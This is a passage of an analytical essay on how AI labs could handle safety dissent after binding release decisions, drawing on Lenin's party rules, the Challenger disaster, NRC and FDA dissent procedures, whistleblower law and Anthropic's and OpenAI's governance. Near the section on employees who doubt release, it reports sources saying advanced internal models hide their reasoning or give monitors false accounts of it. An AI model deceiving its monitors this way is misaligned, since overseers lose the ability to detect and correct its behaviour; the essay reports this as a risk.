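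The rule binds only members, so a researcher who resigns is no longer bound by it. But the researcher also loses access to the logs, which leaves the company without someone who knew what to look for in them.

### A launch has no polling day

Lenin asked party members to keep quiet during an election to the Duma, which ended on a known date. But if the "definite action" is making a model available, it has no set end date and lasts until the company retires the model. The researchers could have to wait a year or more to say publicly that the filter was weak.

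Even a model's retirement might not free its critics to speak, because the company will probably be launching a successor by then. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra the next month. At that pace, a company that treated every launch as a new campaign could silence its critics permanently without announcing a ban.

A lab can limit how long dissenters must stay quiet by defining the binding action as the launch itself and giving it an end date, such as fourteen days after the model goes on sale. It should announce that date before the vote, when nobody yet knows who will lose, because setting it afterwards would let the winning side decide how long the silence lasts.

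But fourteen days is still too long to wait for some information. If a researcher sees a real attack on the second day, the company needs to hear about it that day. Lenin wanted silence because criticism might lose the party votes. A report to the monitoring team would at most embarrass the company, so the company should never treat new evidence of danger as criticism that can wait.

### Models that a company can withdraw

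Most frontier developers host their strongest models on computers they control, and customers send requests over the internet. A developer can tighten a hosted model's filter, limit who uses the model or switch it off. If the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can keep a copy and remove the safeguards.

Dissent after release is therefore worth much more for hosted models. In the earlier worked example, five reviewers voting by majority wrongly released 5.8 percent of unsafe models. That figure stops at the vote. If continuing dissent leads the company to correct 60 percent of those mistakes, the share of unsafe models that stay out is:

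- 5.8% × (1 − 0.60) = 2.3%

If people are afraid to speak and the company corrects only 20 percent, the share is:

- 5.8% × (1 − 0.20) = 4.6%

Both correction rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured them at an AI lab. They show only that two labs with identical committees and votes could leave very different numbers of unsafe models in use.

Speed matters as well. Imagine that each model stays on sale for twelve months, and that corrections take one month at the outspoken lab and three at the fearful one. The average time that a wrongly released model stays available is then:

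- outspoken lab: 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 12 = 5.4 months
- fearful lab: 0.20 × 3 + 0.80 × 12 = 10.2 months

Withdrawing a hosted model can prevent most of the future harm, even though it doesn't undo past attacks and customers who have built products on it will press the company to keep it running.

With published weights, the correction rate in this calculation is zero, so the figure stays at 5.8 percent. The three researchers could still warn likely victims or help stop the next release, but they couldn't recall the copies. Nearly all useful dissent about published weights therefore has to come before publication. An appeal to the board should suspend a release of weights, while a hosted model can reasonably launch before the board decides.

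### Engineers who objected to the Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that freezing weather would stiffen the rubber rings that sealed the boosters' joints, and they had no flight experience with the rings below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. NASA managers challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers then asked for a break to talk among themselves, and one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers voted to launch, and the engineers in the room had no vote.

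Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people aboard died. A presidential commission later found that the officials who gave final approval for the launch had not known about the engineers' objection.

Two of the Thiokol dissenters had tried options that a lab might offer its staff. Roger Boisjoly had recorded his objection six months earlier, in a memo warning his managers that the joint could kill a crew. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch, so a manager in Utah signed it instead. When someone else can sign instead, a refusal is a weak protection unless those higher up learn about it.

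Both men gave evidence to the commission and suffered for it. Thiokol took away much of McDonald's job, then put him in charge of redesigning the joint after members of Congress threatened the company's contracts. Colleagues shunned Boisjoly, and he left.

NASA adopted its formal dissent rule, which allows appeals up to the Administrator, only after it lost Columbia in 2003. Such a rule would have addressed the failure in 1986 to tell the people who made the final decision to launch Challenger that engineers had objected. It might not have helped McDonald afterwards, because he worked for a contractor.

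### Differing opinions at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has published better figures on how people use such procedures. Its staff can file a non-concurrence before managers make a final decision, and a differing professional opinion to challenge a position the agency has already adopted. A panel reviews the challenge and reports to a senior manager, who decides. *NRC's Decision Making*, an article from the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), notes that the person who files the opinion can nominate one panel member.

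The NRC's procedure for differing opinions is close to formal dissent, and it took a long time to work properly. In 2000 the agency's inspector general found that some cases had stayed open for years and that staff strongly believed filing would harm their careers. A review panel recommended a right of appeal and a 120-day limit (NRC, 2002). In its revised directive, the NRC (2004) promised an independent review and protection from retaliation "in any form".

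Staff filed 28 differing opinions over roughly the next ten years, according to the NRC (2014), and the agency decided 24 of them. It makes hundreds or thousands of decisions a year, so the procedure didn't stop its work. The agency surveyed the twelve filers who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said managers had heard their views, seven said the process had added value to the final decision, and six had received an award. The results are encouraging, but the survey left out everyone who had quit.

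The wider workforce was less confident. Only 15 percent of employees said they would be unwilling to use the procedure, but 18 percent worried that it could affect their careers and another 46 percent weren't sure.

People who had objected before a decision reported much worse treatment. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a survey of staff who had filed non-concurrences. Three quarters reported poor performance reviews afterward, 63 percent felt that colleagues or managers had excluded them from work, and 25 percent thought they had missed a promotion. Only 32 percent said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. The survey was voluntary, so people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, but the inspector general's office substantiated several of the complaints about performance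 reviews.

Fear of retaliation persisted at the NRC. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) quotes a 2015 survey in which 68 percent of employees said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation. One in five had heard of someone receiving a negative reaction within the past year. Lochbaum wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists and persistently criticized the agency, but these figures come from the agency's own study, which also found five reports of possible reprisals in three years. In 2019, fifteen years after the agency promised to protect dissenters, an NRC plan still called for staff to prepare options for reporting retaliation.

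Even a fair review can come too late. The UCS article describes a nuclear plant with a badly damaged emergency diesel generator, which supplies power if the plant loses its outside connection. The agency's licence let the reactor run for ten days without the generator. The owner asked for 21 days and then for up to 62, and the agency agreed to both. Staff challenged the approvals through differing opinions, but a review may take 120 days, so the 62-day permission could expire before anyone ruled on it. AI launches happen faster, and a lab that copied the 120-day limit would often rule on a model it had already replaced.

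A written record can also be useful to people outside the organisation. In September 2026, senators reviewing a broad rewrite of the NRC's rules sent a letter asking for the non-concurrences its staff had filed (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). The NRC also checks whether workers at the companies it regulates feel free to raise safety concerns. It sent the nuclear company Holtec a "chilling effect letter" after an inspection found a chilled work environment there (NRC, 2026). No regulator inspects AI labs in this way.

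### A drug approved over its reviewers' objections

In 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to decide whether to approve eteplirsen, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease that mostly affects boys. The main trial had enrolled twelve patients. The drug was meant to raise levels of a muscle protein they lacked, but after more than three years of treatment the average was still under 1 percent of normal. The agency's outside advisers voted seven to six that the evidence wasn't good enough for accelerated approval, and its own review team agreed with the majority.

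Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, decided to approve the drug. Ellis Unger, a senior review official, appealed to the agency's board for scientific disputes. The board's chair, the FDA's acting chief scientist, shared many of Unger's concerns. The commissioner, Robert Califf, nevertheless deferred to Woodcock, and the FDA approved the drug that September. The agency published the objections along with the decision, and Unger continued to work there.

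The FDA treated its dissenters very well by the standards of most organisations. They put their objections on the public record, appealed to the head of the agency and kept their jobs. They still lost, and the drug stayed on the market. The agency required the company to run another trial to confirm the benefit and submit a final report in 2021, but the company missed that deadline by years.

Protecting people who object is therefore separate from correcting mistakes. The approval had a condition that could have reopened it, but missing the deadline had no automatic consequence. A lab that promises to review a release after a particular test should also decide in advance what happens if nobody finishes the test.

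### OpenAI's exit terms and the letter of 2024

AI developers have handled dissent less formally, and for several years OpenAI's contracts restricted what people could say even after they left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in 2024, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. After press coverage, OpenAI said it would not enforce such terms.

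OpenAI's exit terms were harsher than Lenin's rule in one respect. A Bolshevik who left the party could criticise it immediately, whereas a departing OpenAI employee had to choose between criticising the company and keeping a large part of their savings, under a restriction with no end date.

That June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks and to create an anonymous route for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also wanted protection for people who went public after other routes had failed, but accepted that companies could guard their trade secrets. This moderate proposal fits well with a binding decision because it puts internal routes first.

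Internal policies at OpenAI and Anthropic have improved since then, but they still offer little to a researcher who thinks the company made a bad decision while following its own rules.

Trust is still low. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and her former colleagues probably can't either. That uncertainty alone could make them more careful about what they say.

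### Resignations and the letter of 2026

When Jan Leike resigned as a leader of OpenAI's long-term safety research in May 2024, he wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He then joined Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026) attributes the founders' departure from OpenAI to worries that it put commercial growth before safety.

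Resignations attract attention and can create alternatives, but they do little about the model in dispute. If the three researchers leave, the next vote on a filter may be nine to nothing, and the committee will look more united even though it has worse evidence. Anthropic's history also suggests that leaving doesn't settle the argument, since some of its employees now have similar fears about their executives.

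In July 2026, staff tried a different approach by signing *Pacing the Frontier (2026)*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It had 1,134 signatures on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. Leo Gao of OpenAI added that going slower would help but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

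The letter easily passes Lenin's test because it concerns general policy and doesn't oppose any company's launch. It is also weak evidence that staff can defy their bosses, because signing a letter that your chief executive has signed takes less courage than telling him that an imminent launch is a mistake. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

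### What the law protects

California has the most developed law on this subject in the United States. Under SB 53 (State of California, 2025), a frontier developer may not punish certain safety employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter.

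The law helps employees who sue. They have to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished them the same way without the report. This is valuable in disputes like the January dismissal, where each side gives a different reason for it.

But the law might not cover the three researchers' worry. A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition includes cyberattacks only if a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight, so LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that it excludes attacks directed by a human, however large. The researchers fear that kind of attack because they expect criminals to get past the filter and use the model.

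They would have a stronger case if the company had broken its own safety framework or misled the public about it, since any employee can report a violation of the law. If the committee honestly judged the filter adequate, there might be no violation to report. LawAI also notes that the state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, and that the law doesn't cover contractors, whom labs often use to test models. The NRC's procedure for differing opinions is open to contractors.

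European law protects more people. The EU's whistleblower directive covers contractors, former staff and whistleblowers' relatives who might face retaliation, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. It can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. However, the directive focuses on breaches of EU law, so it might not protect someone who reports a launch that was legal but unwise.

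The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would protect reports of any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't require that a law was broken, so it would fit the researchers' case much better. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed a similar text, which also covers contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026. Sayidali and colleagues call the bill the strongest proposal so far but find three significant gaps in it.

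These American measures protect appeals to an authority, but none gives a researcher a general right to talk to a newspaper. The authority may also have little power to act. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law.

### Outsiders inside the companies

An outside assessor can say things an employee might not dare to, because the company doesn't decide the assessor's promotions. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. The next month, OpenAI gave access to four organisations, including METR. They publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

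These assessors could give the three researchers a third option besides writing an internal memo or going to a reporter. An assessor with access to the tests could check whether the filter breaks and publish the result without revealing how to break it. But the assessors have no vote on a release, OpenAI's assessors each work within an agreed scope, and a company that invited them could decline to renew the arrangement.

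The government may take some of that choice away. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before any deployment, including internal use. The Commerce Secretary could then block a release. Most of the bill's measures would take effect after 18 months.

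### Employees who doubt that models can be released

In November 2026, Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted their strongest models could ever be released safely. The companies had not yet released those models, so the sources were speaking before the decision, when even strict democratic centralism allows open argument. They still spoke anonymously and to a journalist. Confidentiality rules may explain this as well as fear does, but either way, much of the public knows about the debate only because people went outside official channels.

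Some of them told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. One researcher worried that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give monitors a false account of it.

That last point is a serious problem for anyone who relies on correction after release. The calculation with 60 percent assumed that somebody notices the mistake. If a model conceals what it is doing, the logs may look fine and the dissenters may have no new evidence to show the committee. For such models, most of the useful dissent has to come before release, as it does for published weights.

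Both companies replied that safety could slow their releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, for example, that the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security work. Amodei has also promised not to speed up training and deployment until the company is confident enough about safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine. These are commitments by management, and they don't specify what happens when management is confident about safety and its researchers aren't.

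### Leaks, delay and selective disclosure

Managers have good reasons to worry about protected dissent. If staff know that a colleague can take the committee's discussion to a reporter, they may stop speaking frankly in the meeting, and the company would lose the open debate that justified making its decision binding. Leaks can also reveal an attack method or help a competitor.

A leaker can be accurate and still mislead. The three researchers might tell a newspaper that they had beaten the filter but leave out that it took three weeks and inside knowledge. The company may be unable to correct the story without describing the attack. Lenin made much the same complaint in 1917, when Kamenev's article exposed a secret plan and the party couldn't answer it openly.

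Delay is easier to estimate. In the earlier example of a thousand models, the majority releases about six of the unsafe ones and 892 of the safe ones. If dissent corrects 60 percent of the mistaken releases, it removes about 3.5 unsafe models. If it also leads the company to suspend 2 percent of the safe models, it interrupts about 18 of them. The company then suspends about five safe models for each unsafe one it catches. That is worthwhile if an unsafe model could help someone shut down a hospital, but not if the worst it could do is insult users.

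NRC staff filed only two or three differing opinions a year, which suggests that formal dissent doesn't have to overwhelm an organisation. The number may be low partly because staff were afraid, so a lab that made dissent safer should expect more of it.

Requiring stricter silence is a poor way to prevent leaks. Some people leak because they are careless or want attention, and no procedure will stop them. Others leak because they believe nobody inside will listen, and a credible internal answer could persuade at least some of them to wait. A simple partial remedy for selective disclosure is to publish the majority's reasons and the dissent together, as courts do and as the FDA did with eteplirsen.

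### Terms on which both can last

Safety dissent can survive a binding release decision if the duty to cooperate is narrow and temporary and people outside the launch team can reopen the decision. The records of the NRC and the FDA suggest this is achievable, though neither agency managed it completely.

At a minimum, the duty to abide by a release decision should cover only the launch and end on a date the lab sets before the vote. Until then, those who lost the vote would do their assigned work properly or hand it over, and would not sabotage the launch or campaign against it. They could report new evidence of danger at any time, whether internally, to a regulator or to an outside assessor. After the end date, they could criticise the decision in public as long as they did not reveal attack methods or genuine trade secrets. No contract should extend the ban on public criticism past the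 day they leave the lab.

Someone who didn't make the decision should answer each recorded objection in writing, within days for a hosted model and before release for published weights. That person's job must not depend on the executive who wanted the launch. The Chinese Communist Party's rules allowed Peng Dehuai to reserve his opinion, but this didn't help him at Lushan because Mao, whom he had criticised, controlled the outcome. A lab should also check every year what has happened to the careers of people who objected, and show the results to its board.

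The lab then needs triggers that reopen the decision without anyone having to win an argument about whether to reopen it. For the model with the filter, they might look like this:

| Trigger | What happens |
|---|---|
| Attacks get past the filter more often than a limit set before launch | The company restricts access the same day, and the committee votes again within a week |
| Anyone finds an easier attack than those the committee considered | The committee meets within two days |
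| The monitoring team becomes smaller than the committee assumed, or can no longer follow what the model is doing | The company accepts no new customers until the team can do its job again |
| The company wants to publish the weights or sell to a new kind of customer | The committee holds a new vote, with new objections and appeals |
| Ninety days pass, or a promised test misses its deadline | Access narrows to trusted customers unless the committee votes to continue |

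Fixing the numbers in advance matters more than their exact values. Any employee should be able to report that a trigger has occurred, and someone outside the product team should check the report. The last row addresses the problem in the eteplirsen case by making inaction hurt the people who want to keep the model on sale.

The ninety-day review should also compare each side's predictions with what happened. If nobody outside the lab has bypassed the filter, the committee should record that too, because it will have to decide how much weight to give the same three researchers next time.

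## Where the comparison between a party and a company fails

In 1906 the losers of a vote in Lenin's party could campaign to replace the leaders at the next congress. The three researchers can file an excellent objection and get a careful written answer, but they can't vote out the people who wrote it, because an AI lab's employees don't elect the release committee, the chief executive or the board.

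### Members and employees

On paper, authority in the party came from its members. They chose delegates, the delegates chose the Central Committee, and half the membership could force an extra congress. In a company, authority starts with the owners. Shareholders elect directors, directors appoint the chief executive, and the chief executive's managers hire everyone else. The Soviet party worked much the same way once Stalin's Secretariat controlled appointments, but its leaders had to pretend that the members had chosen them, while a chief executive can openly say that the directors made the appointment.

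Another difference is that party members pay dues, while employees draw a salary and often own shares. Many people join AI labs out of conviction, and it helps keep them there. But a party member who stops believing has little material reason to stay, while an employee who stops believing may stay another two years to collect shares.

The consequences of expulsion vary widely among parties. When E. P. Thompson left the British Communist Party in 1956, he lost comrades but no income. Under Stalin, expulsion could lead to prison or execution. A researcher dismissed by a lab loses a salary, any unvested shares and access to the model that worried them, although a rival will probably offer another job. A lab therefore has much less power over dissenters than a ruling party, but it may have more than a small legal party.

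A party's congress sets its programme, and members can campaign to change it. A company's charter states its purpose, and under Delaware law the board and the shareholders normally amend the charter together. Employees can argue that a launch betrays that purpose, but they have no vote on it as employees.

People outside a company can also hold it to account for its decisions. Customers have contracts, lenders expect repayment, regulators can impose fines, and shareholders can sue the directors. The Bolshevik Central Committee had no shareholders who could sue its members over their vote for an uprising.

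### What directors owe, and to whom

Most large American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have at some stage incorporated in Delaware, so its law is the usual reference. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company owe it and its shareholders a duty of care, which means informing themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which means putting the company's interests ahead of their own.

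These duties leave directors room for caution, because courts generally won't second-guess a decision made in good faith, with reasonable information and no personal stake. The board in the invented case could delay the model by six weeks and explain that a scandal over the filter would cost more than the delay. Its legal position would be weaker if it said it was sacrificing shareholders' interests for the good of humanity. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a measure that the controlling owners of Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, had adopted to defend against eBay, a minority shareholder. The owners argued that they were protecting the site's public-service culture, but the court held that a for-profit company couldn't openly reject the aim of making money for its shareholders.

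Directors must also make a good-faith effort to learn about the dangers central to their business. After contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people, a shareholder sued the directors. Delaware's Supreme Court let the suit proceed in 2019 because the board appeared to have no system for monitoring food safety. An AI lab's directors might face a similar claim if they never arranged to hear about failed safety tests. But the suit was over harm to the company, and the duty protects people outside the company only indirectly.

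Directors of a public benefit corporation have a broader duty. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, lists three things the company's directors must balance: the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that this corporate form allows a board to pursue all three at once. Anthropic's directors could therefore delay the launch to protect strangers without having to give a commercial reason.

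The directors could also decide to launch. The law doesn't fix how much weight each interest gets, and courts defer to directors who make an informed decision and have no personal stake in it. A hospital that fears attacks through the filter can't sue to enforce the balance, because only shareholders can. Those who sue must together own at least 2 percent of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million is about 24,000 shares. Listing the company therefore made this duty easier to enforce, but only for people who can afford a stake.

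Directors' duties also conflict with party discipline. A party can instruct its members in parliament how to vote, as the Bolsheviks did, but a director has to use independent judgment on the company's behalf. The director can't promise to follow a caucus or to keep quiet about a danger once the majority has voted.

### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic completed its listing on 20 November by selling 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes the five resulting classes of stock, only two of which carry a claim on the company's profits.

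| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes between them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the seven founders | "Certain limited matters" | No |
| F | One share, held by the founders' company | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires it | Yes |
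| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |

General matters include electing the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The founders keep their 50.1 percent however many new shares the company issues. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A stock that they generally can't change the outcome of any shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote".

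Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares make up about 5 percent of the company, so the seven founders together own about 10 percent. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their holdings, which would leave them with about 2 percent of the company and just over half of the general votes.

According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), which reprints a Reuters report on an early copy of the prospectus, the trust elects four of the board's seven directors. The Class F and Class A shares elect the other three, who include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the company's president and the board's chair. To form a board majority, the founders need at least one director whom the trust elected.

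### Four founders out of seven

The closest real parallel to democratic centralism at an AI developer is the arrangement among the seven members of the Founder LLC, a limited liability company that owns Anthropic's Class F share and casts its votes as a single block. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, points out that any four members can decide how to cast the whole block. If four want a merger and three don't, the LLC casts all 50.1 percent of the vote for the merger. Those four would together own less than 6 percent of Anthropic.

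The rule works like Lenin's at two levels. The majority of the founders binds the minority, and the founders' block then outvotes every other shareholder. It differs in what happens when the leaders can't agree. Without a majority in the LLC, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. Suppose three founders favour a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while Class A holders split 60 to 40 in favour:

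- votes in favour = 0.60 × 50.1% + 0.60 × 49.9% = 60%

The one founder who abstained has in effect handed the decision to the outside shareholders. Lenin's rules had no equivalent, because a divided Central Committee didn't have to follow the views of ordinary members, and in early 1918 it didn't wait for them.

The LLC's discipline is also much lighter than a party's. It governs how a share is voted, but nothing in the published descriptions obliges the three losing founders to defend the result or stop criticising it. Founders are also hard to purge, because they lose their place in the LLC only if they quit, die, sell too many shares or are removed for "cause", and not for losing a vote. The Class F share disappears if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days.

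However, shareholders don't vote on releases, so the Founder LLC wouldn't decide whether to launch the model with the weak filter. It has influence through its members Dario Amodei, who takes part in release decisions as chief executive, and Jared Kaplan, who became Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. They have two of the seven votes that control three board seats. But as directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei owe their legal duties to Anthropic, and four of the seven founders can't order them to vote a certain way. The three researchers didn't choose the seven founders, can't join them and have no part in their debate.

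Even some senior people are outside it. Wise notes that Benjamin Mann, whom people often call a co-founder, isn't a member.

### What employees can vote on

The Class E shares give Anthropic's staff a formal vote that comes with their jobs, which is rare. Before the company filed its prospectus, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report that employees would cast tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. The cover of the prospectus confirms that Class E shares vote "only on certain limited matters," which are listed in later sections.

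Together, two commentaries on Anthropic's S-1 filing suggest that the Class E vote covers changes to the company's system of checks. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes it as a vote on "specified protections", and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Neither lists the exact matters covered or states the majority required, and neither describes Class E as a vote on releases or on the choice of chief executive.

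If Mowshowitz is right, the founders need the staff's agreement to defeat the trust, so employees could protect the trust by refusing. But they could block only that kind of proposal, and this wouldn't help the researchers get six more weeks for the filter. Employees would also have to side with the trust against the founders who hired them, and in the best-known dispute of this kind, at OpenAI, the staff sided with the chief executive.

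### The trust and its critics

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people without a financial stake would choose most of its directors. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors with the right incentives for decisions whose consequences would reach far beyond the company. As Popular AI points out, the trustees don't manage the company. They influence it mainly by choosing directors and giving advice.

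Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. This makes them independent of shareholders, but neither staff nor the public can replace them. A party congress was supposed to prevent leaders from choosing their own successors.

In October, the blogger loops complained in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that the agreement governing the trust wasn't public, so outsiders couldn't tell who might dissolve the trust or whether it had promised to appoint particular people. The post also describes how a vacancy weakened the trust before the listing. The trust was entitled to four board seats, a majority, but had filled only three. That left three directors on each side, and Dario Amodei could break most ties.

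Mowshowitz thinks the trust's membership makes it look like a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". Lichtenberg's account of its four members supports this view. Neil Shah runs a global health organisation, Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a physicist who advises the government on national security. Anthropic lists AI safety among the trust's fields of expertise, but none of the four has made it their main career.

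A defender could answer that trustees pick directors rather than judge filters, so independence and experience of large institutions matter more. This is reasonable as long as the trustees choose at least one director who can tell a good safety test from a bad one. The trust also matters more over time. Its share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic once enough of the founders have left.

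### Who controls the other developers

OpenAI has a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, in the role that a trust has at Anthropic. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation owned about 26 percent of the company but could appoint and remove all the company's directors. Microsoft owned about 27 percent, and employees and other investors owned the rest. The foundation's directors choose their successors, much as Anthropic's trustees do. At the time, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the foundation couldn't be much of a check on the company.

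OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, but as part of its restructuring, Delaware's attorney general secured a commitment that its directors would consider only the company's mission on safety and security, and not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the usual duty to balance the two. For the filter, it is a better rule on paper than Anthropic's, because a director couldn't lawfully count lost sales as a reason to launch. If OpenAI goes public with these arrangements intact, its new shareholders won't choose its directors either.

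Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary company whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held a narrow majority of the votes in 2025 through shares that carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg had about 60 percent of the votes at Meta. SpaceX owns xAI, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes, and the Reuters report says that SpaceX's listing concentrated power with Elon Musk. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had given up its status as a public benefit corporation in 2024. One person can win a shareholder vote at Meta or SpaceX, while at Anthropic it takes four. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have no body like the trust or the foundation to choose their directors.

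The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* describes supervoting shares as protecting founders from shareholder pressure. Investors have mostly tolerated them. The finance professor Jay Ritter, whose figures Lichtenberg quotes, found that 41 percent of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, against about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades. Technology companies that went public with more than one class beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand control, so the higher returns don't show that founder control makes companies better.

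### The staff revolt at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to a nonprofit, no shareholder could vote it out, and it had clear legal authority to fire him. Altman was reinstated anyway, which shows that formal powers don't always settle such disputes.

Within three days of Sam Altman's dismissal, most of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal as a director. Altman was back within a week. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) attributes his return to the staff revolt and huge pressure from investors, and notes that most of the directors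 who had removed him left.

OpenAI's employees prevailed over the board, which held all the votes, because they could leave together and a lab is worth very little without its researchers. If they had left, the directors would have kept control of a company with almost no staff. A party can lose most of its members and still keep its name, its newspaper and its rules, as the Bolsheviks' rivals often found.

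Many of the signatories had a financial reason to sign. They owned a stake in the company, and the dismissal put in doubt a planned sale that would have let them cash in some of it at a valuation of about $86 billion. This doesn't show that AI researchers care more about money than safety, because the board never explained its reasons properly, so the staff weren't choosing between Altman and a particular safety measure. A later review found that trust between the board and Altman had broken down, and didn't trace the dismissal to concerns about product safety. Unlike in a secret ballot, colleagues could also see who had signed. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that some employees had feared retaliation, as well as the company's collapse.

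We can therefore learn little from the revolt about how the same people would have voted in a secret ballot, with the evidence in front of them, on whether to delay a dangerous model. The revolt does show that employees with shares can be a chief executive's strongest allies against a board. At Anthropic, a similar crisis might begin with the trust's directors dismissing Dario Amodei. If founders and employees together can overrule the trust, the staff could then get him reinstated by vote instead of by threatening to leave, as OpenAI's staff did.

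### Whether elected staff control would favour safety

A lab could make itself more like a party by letting its employees elect some directors. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, staff generally elect half of the supervisory board, which appoints the managers. However, the chair usually comes from the shareholders' side and can break a tie.

The argument for giving employees a vote at an AI lab is that they know things investors don't. They see the failed tests, and many say the failures frighten them. But staff pressure has worked at a company without a vote. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a protest against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse.

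Project Maven was a small contract, though, and losing it barely touched the value of anyone's shares. A delay to a leading model is different. Suppose an employee owns $2 million in shares and a six-week delay would lower the price by 3 percent:

- cost of the delay to the employee = $2,000,000 × 0.03 = $60,000

The same employee is very unlikely to be hurt by an attack that gets through the filter. They may still follow their conscience, but doing so would cost them $60,000, whereas a Bolshevik who voted to postpone a strike faced no comparable financial loss.

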